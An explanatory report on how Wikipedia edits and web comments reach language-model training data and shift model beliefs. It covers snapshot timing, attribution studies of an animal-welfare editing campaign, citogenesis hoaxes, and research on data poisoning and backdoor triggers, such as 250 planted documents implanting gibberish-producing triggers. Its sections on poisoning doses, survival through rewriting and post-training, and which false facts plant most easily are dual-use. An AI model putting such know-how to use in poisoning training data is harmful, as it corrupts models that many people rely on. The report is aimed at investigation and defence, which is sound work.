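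Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to Wikimedia before publishing. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the system, apparently more for reliability than to prevent poisoning. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), staff decided on 12 January 2026 to publish a new set of files and stop the mid-month snapshots. The task mentions neither a random order nor a holding period.

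Moving from two snapshots a month to one halves the chance that a short-lived error gets into a snapshot by accident, but it doesn't stop edits timed to coincide with a snapshot. An error that does get in stays in the newest available snapshot for a month, whereas a cleaner snapshot would previously have replaced it within three weeks.

Wikimedia's old export process copies pages from the wikis during each run. The new one, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, writes its files from a central table of revisions that Wikimedia continually updates. By February 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, new edits were reaching that table hourly, with a daily check for anything missing.

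The table is close to complete but can lag slightly. In an August 2025 check reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*, about 99.6% of one day's changes had arrived correctly within 24 hours. If one of the missing changes were a revert, the table would briefly show the bad version as current. The old process also has gaps, and engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator say it frequently skips entries because of errors.

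The switch is only partial. Wikimedia has deprecated the old full-history files and the old files of current pages of every kind, but it has no plan to retire the old file that contains just articles and a few related pages. Developers may well keep using that file because it is a convenient source of training text. The estimates by Carlini and colleagues describe the old process as it ran in 2022, and nobody has published equivalent figures for the new files. An investigator should therefore record which file a developer used as well as its date.

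### Live feeds to AI companies

Some companies no longer need to wait for a snapshot, because Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, can stream changes to customers as they happen. In January 2026 it announced a group of partners that includes Amazon. It also has a three-year partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, whose assistant Le Chat uses the data.

A live feed delivers both a bad edit and its revert, so how long the error lasts depends on the customer's system. If the system overwrites its copy of a page with each new version, it will drop the error soon after Wikipedia does. If it stores every version and the customer later trains on all of them, an edit that stood for one minute could end up in the training text. If the customer instead freezes a private snapshot to prepare a training set, outsiders who don't know the date can't time an edit to it, but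 investigators also can't look up what the snapshot contained.

A feed can also make screening easier. Since May 2024, the service has attached information to each version of an article, including a score for how likely editors are to revert it, any maintenance tags, and a flag for breaking news. A customer could hold back versions with a high score for a day or two, which would amount to the holding period that Carlini and colleagues proposed. These companies have not said publicly whether they do this. The score may not help much with an edit that looks routine, such as a change from one plausible founding year to another.

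Alongside its live data, Wikimedia Enterprise publishes a static dataset of English and French articles on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and updated it in May 2026. Anyone who trains a model on that dataset gets the version of each page it contains, regardless of later edits to Wikipedia.

### Text from the wider web

Outside Wikipedia, the web has no single official snapshot and no common group of editors to revert bad changes. Graf and colleagues' HALFLIFE method estimates how often text that an outsider adds to a web page reaches a training set. It multiplies the probabilities that the text passes each step, given that it passed the one before. For reader comments, there are three steps.

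| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The 3.4% comes from a search of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl for signs of a comment system. The 5.5% combines the three filters described earlier. The chance that a comment can be posted on a randomly chosen page and then reaches the training set is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about one in 750. For a comment already on a page, the chance is the one in 25 given earlier.

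Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison fairly measures how much of the web is open to outsiders, but it assumes that they comment on every page that allows it. A model also learns far more about a museum from an encyclopedia article about it than from a comment under an unrelated recipe.

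Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend less on the wording of its comments than on the rest of the page. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues didn't consider significant.

A single failed step is enough to keep text from being collected. Advertisements, for example, also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but most pages load them only after a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages before that happens. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements.

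The 0.13% estimate comes from one set of tools, and other developers filter differently. The study simulated the comments in stored copies of pages, so it didn't test whether live sites would have blocked them. Commercial crawlers may also collect different pages than Common Crawl does.

The same method works for a Wikipedia edit, but the steps are different. An edit that stood for three days has a 10% chance of being in a monthly snapshot. About 64% of the documents in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks source contributed any text to Olmo 3's main training phase. If cleaning leaves the year intact, the chance that the edit reached that phase directly from Wikipedia is 0.10 × 0.64, or 6.4%. If an investigator finds 1897 in the snapshot, the 10% becomes 100% and the result rises to 64%. These figures don't measure how much the collected text changes the model's answers.

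### Which claims survive rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting by having GPT-4o mini rephrase pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia. The product claims mentioned earlier kept their meaning in 65.3% of documents. Random characters survived in only 1.2%, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%.

The contrast was sharpest when Graf and colleagues planted passages containing both harmful answers and a nonsense word meant to act as a trigger. After rewriting, the substance of the answers survived in 70% of documents and the trigger in 6.7%. Rewriting is evidently much better at removing text that looks odd than at removing false statements in ordinary prose.

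The claim that a museum opened in 1897 is ordinary prose, so it would probably survive at least as well as the product claims, though the experiment didn't include dates. The rewriting model might correct a false date for a famous event, but it is unlikely to have enough information about Tarn Street to do the same there.

Rewriting also makes the claim harder to trace. Searching the training text for the exact Wikipedia sentence may find nothing, even if the year appears in a reworded sentence. The investigator should search for the museum's name near either year and read the results. If the developer has published the rewritten text, the investigator should search that, because the original web pages will not show what the model was trained on.

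## Estimating how far an edit or a campaign moves a model

An edit that reaches a training set may change a model's answers or have no detectable effect. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tried to measure the effect of a real editing campaign, but their measurements don't support their conclusion that it has already shaped how the leading chatbots handle the campaign's subject. Better evidence comes from experiments that plant claims in pretraining text, the text a model learns from in its first and longest phase of training.

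### A campaign across 115 pages

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The study covers 125 of their edits on 115 pages. Brazilek and colleagues describe the edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the researchers disclose their ties to animal welfare organisations.

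They used two data attribution methods. Training on a passage nudges a model's weights in the direction that makes the passage more probable, and this set of nudges is called a gradient. The simpler method, TrackStar, calculates the gradients for a passage and a question, then scores how closely they point the same way. A high score means that training on the passage should also make the question easier to predict.

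For this test, the researchers paired 36 welfare sections with other sections of the same articles, such as company histories. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 sections for each of 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people. Welfare sections made up 68% of the top five for the welfare questions and 51.7% for the other questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

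TrackStar can score a passage that the model never trained on, so a high score doesn't show that the passage influenced the model. MAGIC comes closer to showing influence. It records the state of training at every step, then works backwards to estimate how much removing each document would have changed the model's prediction error on a question.

The researchers applied MAGIC while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on 236 documents, 118 of them welfare passages from the campaign and 118 random pieces of other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the run with the documents in five different orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions all came from the campaign. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from it.

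To check these estimates, they compared MAGIC's predictions for five subsets of documents with the results of leaving each subset out. The predicted ranking was right in all ten runs. They report a probability below 10⁻²³ that a single run would match by chance. That can't be correct, because five subsets have only 120 possible orders, so a random ranking would match with probability 1/120. Ten perfect matches are still good evidence that MAGIC's calculations were accurate.

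Passages with specific, dated details most consistently ranked highest. One described a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from battery cages, and another described a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. Short statements of politicians' positions tended to rank low. These rankings may partly reflect the questions, since many asked about company policies.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the welfare passages and another on the unrelated text, and measured the perplexity of each.

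| Model | Perplexity on welfare passages | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on welfare passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

### What the measurements leave open

According to the study's methods section, the researchers trained each model on one of the two sets of text and then tested it on both, so the perplexity score of 8.4 is for welfare passages the model had just trained on. The abstract nevertheless calls this text "held-out", meaning that the model hadn't trained on it. The score shows that the model learned or partly memorised those passages, but not how well it would predict new text about animal welfare.

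The MAGIC result has a similar weakness. The comparison documents were random pieces of Wikipedia, so almost any text about animal welfare would probably have outperformed them on welfare questions. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need welfare text from other writers to separate the effect of the campaign's framing from the effect of its subject.

The questions are also a problem because the published examples, such as "Supermarket D animal welfare", are questions and search phrases with no answers attached. The attribution scores therefore seem to measure how well a model predicts the wording of a question. They don't measure whether its answer would become more critical of the supermarket. The researchers didn't question any chatbots, which they list among the study's limitations.

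Fine-tuning also exaggerates a document's effect compared with ordinary training. The MAGIC run had 59 updates, half of its documents came from the campaign, and no other training followed. In the perplexity test, the log-probability of the welfare passages rose by about 0.35 per token. That is about 16 times the 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure in the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size.

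A more informative test would use the retraining method of Nadkarni and colleagues, including the edited pages in one run and their pre-campaign versions in the other. Researchers would then ask both models about the companies.

### The dilution sum

Brazilek and colleagues argue that their result carries over to much larger models. They assume that a document's influence shrinks in proportion to the total amount of training text. They suppose that a leading model trains on 15 trillion tokens, gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and makes three passes over it, and they compare this with a training set of one trillion tokens for the small model they tested:

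15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) = 15 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.7

Allowing for other factors, they settle on a dilution of two to five times, which they think would leave a meaningful effect.

The calculation uses the wrong baseline. The one trillion tokens represent the text that Llama 3.2 1B learned from before the experiment, but the researchers measured the effect of fine-tuning on 236 documents. Suppose every document had 300 tokens. The campaign's passages would then make up half of the fine-tuning text. In a 15-trillion-token training set, even with their token count multiplied by nine, they would make up about 0.000002%, a share more than 20 million times smaller.

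The effect wouldn't necessarily be 20 million times smaller, since a fact's share of the whole training set is a weak predictor of whether a model learns it. The two kinds of training are too different for a ratio of token counts to convert one result into the other.

The multiplication by nine is also doubtful. In the Pile, giving Wikipedia three times its natural weight means making three passes over it, so multiplying by three for the weight and again for the passes counts the same repetition twice. Counting it once gives a dilution of five. With the 0.68 passes in Olmo 3's main training phase, the same formula gives 22.

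Brazilek and colleagues add that news reports, trade publications and press releases describe the same corporate promises, which reinforces the edits. This coverage may well make a model more likely to learn about the promises. But the model might then have learned about them without the campaign, which makes the edits' own contribution smaller. Even if a model's training data included all 115 pages, those copies may predate the edits.

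The campaign may have influenced current chatbots, particularly on details that few other sources mention, but the study doesn't show that it did, or by how much.

### Slanted claims in pretraining

Graf and colleagues mixed slanted claims into ordinary web text from the start of pretraining, so their results do not need to be converted from fine-tuning. Each model was trained on 40 short questions and answers favouring one company over its rival, repeated to reach the chosen dose. The gain is the increase in how often the model preferred that company's version of a new statement.

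Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so when slanted text made up a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models trained on far more of it. Regrouping the published results allows comparisons between models that trained on roughly the same amount of slanted text.

| Slanted tokens, approximately | Smaller model | Gain in points | Larger model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
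| 270,000 | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 |

In most rows the two gains are close, although slanted text made up about ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training. Before post-training, the amount of slanted text therefore seems to predict the effect better than its share does. This is only a tendency, since the second row fits less well and the gains level off at around 20 points.

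These amounts are far larger than most editing campaigns produce. 270,000 tokens is more than 5,000 question-and-answer pairs of about 50 tokens each, all promoting a single preference. The animal welfare campaign made 125 edits about many different companies and people.

Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its gain, while the models with 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept 25%, 4% and 14%. At lower doses the largest model kept around 20%, but that was only two or three points, which could be noise in a test with 20 statements for each pair of rivals.

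The format of the planted text also mattered. Those figures are for claims formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels and left plain text, which is closer to a Wikipedia article, the gain before post-training was almost as large. After post-training, it was 0.1 points in the 709-million-weight model and slightly below zero in the largest model.

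If the trend continued, a slant learned from plain text would be undetectable in a commercial assistant. But this extrapolates far beyond a model with 1.3 billion weights, and the trend may not apply to dates. Post-training often teaches assistants not to take sides between companies, but that shouldn't affect the year they give for a museum's founding. Developers also turn some Wikipedia passages into questions and answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, and claims labelled as questions and answers still had a gain of 2.2 points in the largest model after post-training.

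In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Zhang and colleagues found clearer signs of persistence. They trained models with 604 million to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, replacing 0.1% of the text with conversations that favoured one side in 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts. In the factual comparisons, the planted side was always wrong. After two kinds of post-training, the models still favoured the planted side more often than unaltered models did. For example, one seven-billion-weight model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

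The dose was very large, about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons if the researchers divided it evenly. The study is best known for finding that poisoning can persist when it affects only 0.001% of the training text, but that result comes from a different attack, in which a secret phrase makes the model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues didn't test false beliefs at that dose.

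They also overestimate how much of the training data someone could alter through Wikipedia. They multiply the estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia that could be altered in time for a snapshot by 4.3%, their figure for Wikipedia's share of OLMo's training data, and get 0.27%. The 4.3% looks like a mistake for the 4.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma, OLMo's training data. Those tokens are actually 0.14% of the data, which gives 0.009%, less than a tenth of the dose they used for beliefs.

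### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could implant a hidden behaviour in every size of model they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

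The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A second behaviour, switching from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

Changing a disputed fact may take more than 250 edits, because other documents usually contradict the edited version, and the number of those documents grows with the training set. A trigger phrase, by contrast, appears nowhere else in the training text, so adding more clean text doesn't weaken what the model learns to associate with it.

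A simple baseline makes the difference clear. Suppose a model gives each possible continuation a probability equal to its share of the training examples:

P(planted version) = planted statements ÷ (planted statements + competing statements)

For a trigger with 250 planted documents, this share is 250 ÷ 250, or 100%, however large the training set is. In an invented example, 250 documents give a false date for a battle and 100 give the true one, so the false date's share is 71%. The training set grew 43-fold between the smallest and largest models in the study. If the documents giving the true date grew in proportion and the false ones stayed at 250, the false date's share would fall to about 5%.

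This baseline doesn't account for how many examples a model needs before it learns anything. The failure with 100 documents shows that a lack of competing text isn't always enough for a model to learn. No one has found the corresponding threshold for an uncontested fact. It may be much lower, because a date, unlike gibberish, is an ordinary continuation of a sentence.

In Souly and colleagues' experiment with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the triggered behaviour, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the data. They didn't test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training.

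A recent theory of poisoning answers a different question. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text as the poisoned share of its training data, ε, increases. The rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share near a well-defined optimum, the exponent *a* should generally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, the exponents weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They reproduce such exponents in a simplified, exactly solvable model by assuming that a few rare examples carry much of the information. Under that assumption, a training rule that limits the influence of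 extreme examples reduces the effect of the poison but also loses useful information.

The exponent matters a great deal at low doses. Reducing the poison a thousandfold reduces the damage a millionfold if the exponent is 2, but only about 63-fold if it is 0.6, one of the values the simplified model can produce.

Halder and colleagues didn't measure targeted beliefs, so their formula can't predict how far an edit shifts a model's belief about one fact. A campaign of fluent, accurate sentences might shift what a model says about a company without worsening its perplexity on ordinary text, in which case a developer who monitored only overall quality would miss the change.

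### When the training text contradicts itself

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour the truth when correct and incorrect statements are equally common. The experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

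Krestnikov scored each model by the correct answer's share of the probability given to the correct answer and all the errors that could have been generated:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% against random errors, so it had a modest preference for the correct answer. The three smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million weights, had no such preference. The largest model scored 48.8% against the consistent false rule, and 49.3% when the answers were the same length, both close to 50%.

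Models were more likely to favour false answers that followed a consistent rule than scattered mistakes. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the choice of errors followed a learnable pattern. Consistency doesn't always protect an error, since models favoured the truth over one other false rule. Two experiments designed to confirm Krestnikov's starting idea, that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, failed to do so.

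The modest preference for truth probably doesn't extend to founding years. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from thousands of problems, and those rules support the correct answer to a new one. No comparable rule makes 1911 a more likely founding year than 1897. For an isolated date, the number and kind of statements giving each year probably matter more than which year is correct.

The experiment also shows that a belief test can mislead if it compares the correct answer with only one error. If three pages give 1911 and three others contain the typing errors 1901, 1917 and 1991, a model that copied these frequencies would give 1911 a probability of 50% and each error about 17%. Because 1911 is three times as probable as any single error, an investigator might conclude that the model could distinguish the correct year from errors. In Krestnikov's 86-million-weight model, comparing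 the correct answer with one error exaggerated the correct answer's advantage three- to fourfold. The measure D compares only two years, so an investigator should also check the probabilities of other plausible years.

When texts conflict, their style can affect which version a model prefers. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with the same number of texts supporting each version. The model preferred details in newspaper-style text over those in novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and over those in social media posts 60.7% of the time. It preferred correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. It showed little preference between newspaper and scientific styles.

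For birth dates, the preference for newspapers over novels reached 80.1%, but it fell to 57.0% when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel. Much of the preference therefore came from the wording of the test.

Li and colleagues think models learn these preferences because some kinds of text agree more often with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added other texts that mostly agreed with one group. The model then preferred that group's claims about new people too, even though each group had only one text about each person. Even a false edit to Wikipedia might benefit from such a preference, because it appears in the same formal prose as the rest of the encyclopedia.

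### Which facts are easiest to move

The facts that Slocum and colleagues planted fall into four groups.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What it has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing directly contradicts it |
| A plausible recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
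| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Related scientific knowledge |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge found throughout the training text |

The recent events were the easiest to plant convincingly. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers searched the model's internal activations for a signal that separated planted falsehoods from true statements. The signal distinguished most of the falsehoods, but it missed every false event dated after the training data ended and three of the five plausible earlier ones.

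Obvious falsehoods needed more documents, and more varied ones, than more plausible claims did. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same, belief in the more plausible claims stayed about the same. For one of the obvious falsehoods, belief as measured by answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

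They also found that stating the claim directly and keeping the details consistent across documents made a large difference. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. This is consistent with the results on newspaper style, because changing the names in a text is different from changing how it is written. These findings suggest that getting the same year onto several pages matters more to a campaign than finding an impressive source to cite, although Wikipedia's editors will still want the source.

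Exact copies of an edit are less useful than independent descriptions of the same fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence often gave an approximately right answer but did worse when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that more varied documents barely changed the answers to direct questions but made models much more likely to use the planted fact elsewhere.

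If an edit changes the founding year on the Tarn Street Museum's Wikipedia page from 1911 to 1897, and the new date reaches the training text only through exact copies of that page, a model may answer 1897 when asked for the founding year but still write a timeline as if the museum opened in 1911. Newspaper articles that give 1897 in their own words would probably do more to make the answer and the timeline agree.

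An investigator can roughly estimate a campaign's effect by combining these findings with the earlier method of counting exposures. The first row of this table is the earlier example of one corrected page against 12 old copies. In the other rows, the marketing firm gets 1897 onto three Wikipedia pages. The last column shows the share of the two years' combined probability that a model would give to 1897 if it copied frequencies.

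| Situation | Exposures to 1897 | Exposures to 1911 | Share for 1897 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edited page, 12 old copies | 0.68 | 6.6 | 9% |
| Three edited pages, 12 old copies | 2.04 | 6.6 | 24% |
| Three edited pages, no old copies | 2.04 | 0 | 100% |
| Three edited pages, 10,000 other pages giving 1911 | 2.04 | 5,500 | 0.04% |

The document counts are invented, and the shares are a baseline rather than a prediction, because a model may learn neither year from so few exposures and post-training may change how it answers. But the table shows why the same three edits could determine what year a model gives for the founding of an obscure museum and have no effect on the date it gives for a famous battle.

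The effects of the animal welfare edits probably vary in the same way. A passage about a small chain's broken promise on eggs may make up most of the training text on that subject, and nothing else in the training text contradicts it. A model's general attitude to farming comes from millions of pages, so 125 edits are unlikely to shift it noticeably.

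## Tracing circular sourcing between Wikipedia, other publications and AI text

Counting exposures treats every page that gives 1897 as a separate statement, even though some may have copied the year from others. Citogenesis can make a page that copied Wikipedia look like a source for Wikipedia. The term comes from Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Citogenesis*, published in November 2011.

Munroe drew the loop in four steps, none of which requires dishonesty after the first. A user writes on Wikipedia that Steven Chu, then the US Energy Secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A rushed writer copies this into an article about Chu. Surprised readers flag the claim on Wikipedia, and an editor finds the article and adds it as a citation. Other writers now have a real source, so they repeat the claim and supply more citations.

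### Claims that acquired their own sources

On 6 February 2012, a British university lecturer warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself on the site as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with a classmate's name, Alan MacMasters, and wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, published in November 2022, the Daily Mirror soon listed the toaster among life-changing British inventions.

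In February 2013, Alex created a separate Wikipedia article about MacMasters, illustrated it with a doctored photograph of himself, and kept adding made-up details. He told the BBC that when the press repeated these claims, "I would cite them, and they would become fact." More than a dozen books eventually named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England included him on a list of 989 people eligible to appear on the £50 note.

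The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old noticed that the photograph looked edited and posted about it on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion less than a day after the post reached them. Checking the dates of the references could have exposed the hoax much earlier, because Alex had made the claim up during the lecture and no source naming MacMasters as the inventor could have been older than that day's edit.

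Another well-known case began on 12 July 2008, when 17-year-old Dylan Breves added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as a private joke. The nickname stayed for six years. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses repeated it, according to Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark*. Unlike a founding year, a nickname can become true through repetition, and this one partly did, because some people began to call coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

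An error about the release year of the Casio F-91W digital watch is a closer parallel to the Tarn Street Museum case. In 2009 somebody added 1991 to the watch's Wikipedia article as the release year, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Enquiries to primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but editors had difficulty removing 1991 because the BBC is usually a reliable source. They restored 1989 only after KSNV, an American television station, published an article in 2019 that described the error and that they could cite.

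### How long hoaxes last and how far they spread

These cases are famous because they lasted, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Kumar, West and Leskovec (*Disinformation on the Web*, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors check new articles soon after creation, and the researchers measured the time between that check and each hoax's flagging.

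Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, while 1% lasted more than a year. The 4% that lasted more than a month amount to about 850 articles, each up long enough to appear in at least one monthly snapshot.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep surviving, so a claim's age is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

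Most of the hoaxes had few readers. Among the 1,175 that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, close to the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. But 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each.

Kumar and colleagues measured how widely other sites referred to the hoaxes by searching five months of Wikipedia's server logs for links that people had followed to the hoax articles. The average was 1.1 links per hoax, counting all search engines together as one link. The median was zero, and 7% had five or more. This method misses most citogenesis, because a newspaper or book can repeat a claim without linking to Wikipedia. For example, at least one nonfiction book presented Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, as real before the hoax came to light in March 2015.

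The study covers only hoaxes that somebody caught, and only whole articles about things that don't exist. Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article. The MacMasters hoax began as one such fact, and a wrong founding year would be another. Such errors may well last longer than hoax articles, because they don't get the review that new articles do.

Reading a page closely is not a reliable way to spot a hoax. When the researchers showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that also used the creator's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject in other articles was right 86% of the time.

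### Counting independent origins

An investigator can test for circular sourcing in four steps.

1. Find the first revision that contains the claim.
2. Find the earliest statement of the claim outside Wikipedia.
3. Discard every source that is later than the first revision and names no other origin for the claim.
4. Count the independent origins that are left.

To find when a claim first appeared in a Wikipedia article, a search that halves the page's history each time needs only about ten checks to cover 1,000 revisions, but it can give the wrong date if the claim was removed and later restored. In 2007 an editor wrote in the article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Another editor removed the claim in 2010, and it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. Anyone who took 2015 as the starting date would wrongly conclude that the source came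 before the Wikipedia claim.

The claim may also have begun on a different page. The article on MacMasters dates from 2013, a year after the edit to the toaster article, so a newspaper list published between the two would look like an earlier, independent source. Kumar and colleagues found that when other articles mentioned a hoax before its own article existed, somebody had often added the mention without logging in, shortly before the hoax article was created. The search should therefore include related pages and other language editions.

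In the second step, the date on a web page can mislead, because the page's owner may have added the sentence later. Saved copies in a web archive help show when it was added. A book published a month after the edit, however, was probably already at the printer when the edit was made, so the investigator should keep it.

A later source passes the third step if it cites an origin of its own, such as the council minutes, and the investigator can confirm that the minutes exist and include the year. Two sources that rely on the minutes count as one origin, as do two newspaper reports based on one press release, even though both reports predate the edit.

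This rule is deliberately strict and will sometimes discard good evidence, such as an article by a reporter who checked the museum's deeds but didn't mention them. Asking the reporter may recover that evidence. If no origin remains, the claim is unsupported, but not necessarily false.

Why Evolution Is True's *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014) describes how two Wikipedia editors tried to verify a term that had its own article and found no use of it that didn't trace back to Wikipedia. The article was deleted. The blog post also points out that websites which copy Wikipedia appear to confirm its errors independently.

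### Twelve pages with one origin

In this invented continuation of the Tarn Street example, a newspaper reporter reads the museum's page on 2 May, while it gives 1897, and repeats that date in an article published on 4 May. By then the historian has restored 1911. In July another editor finds the article, changes the page back to 1897 and cites the article as the source. By autumn, twelve pages give 1897.

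| Pages giving 1897 | Number | Where they got it |
|---|---|---|
| The first newspaper's article | 1 | The museum's Wikipedia page on 2 May |
| The museum's Wikipedia page | 1 | The first newspaper |
| The town's Wikipedia page | 1 | The museum's Wikipedia page |
| Websites that copy Wikipedia | 4 | The museum's Wikipedia page |
| A second newspaper's article | 1 | The first newspaper |
| The tourist office's page | 1 | The second newspaper |
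| Travel blogs | 2 | The tourist office |
| A guide written by a language model | 1 | The travel blogs |

All twelve pages trace back to the edit of 30 April. If that edit cited no source, their only evidence about the museum is one unknown editor's word. An investigator who started from the July edit would wrongly count the newspaper as an independent source.

Agreement among sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a source is four times as likely to give 1897 if that year is right as if it is wrong. Twelve independent sources giving 1897 would multiply the odds in its favour by 4¹², or about 17 million. If eleven of them copied the twelfth, the odds would rise only fourfold, because the copies add no evidence.

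Training makes no such allowance, because it adjusts the weights for each page's text regardless of where the writer got the claim. Suppose three older newspaper articles give 1911, each from its own reporting. With Olmo 3's 0.68 passes for Wikipedia and 0.55 for other web pages, the expected exposure is:

1897: 2 × 0.68 + 10 × 0.55 = 6.86

1911: 3 × 0.55 = 1.65

A model that copied these frequencies would assign about 81% of the two years' combined probability to 1897. Counting each origin once would reduce that share to 25%.

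Deduplication corrects little of this. If it removed three of the four copied Wikipedia pages, the share for 1897 would still be 76%, because the newspapers, the tourist office and the blogs reworded the claim. A model also learns a claim more thoroughly from such restatements than from exact copies.

Retrieval has a similar weakness. An assistant that searches for the founding year may find four of the twelve pages and present their agreement as confirmation.

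### How AI text adds steps to the loop

A language model can now start or extend a loop of circular sourcing. A model asked about an obscure museum, for example, may guess its founding year. If a user adds that guess to Wikipedia, or to an article that Wikipedia's editors will accept as a source, the next snapshot or crawl collects it, and later assistants repeat it.

AI text makes circular sourcing harder to trace in two ways. A claim may first appear in a private chat, with no public revision or date, so the investigator finds only the first published copy. A model may also give the same wrong guess to many people. Two writers who have never read each other's work could then publish the same error, and a comparison of their articles would show no sign of copying.

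The share of Wikipedia's text that models have influenced seems to be small, at least up to the start of 2025. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated it from words that models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They took each word's average frequency in Wikipedia pages from 2018 to 2020 as the expected frequency. They then had GPT-4o mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and measured *r*, the proportional change in each word's frequency. Their estimate of the influenced share combines many words:

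share = Σ (observed − expected) × expected × *r* ÷ Σ (expected × *r*)²

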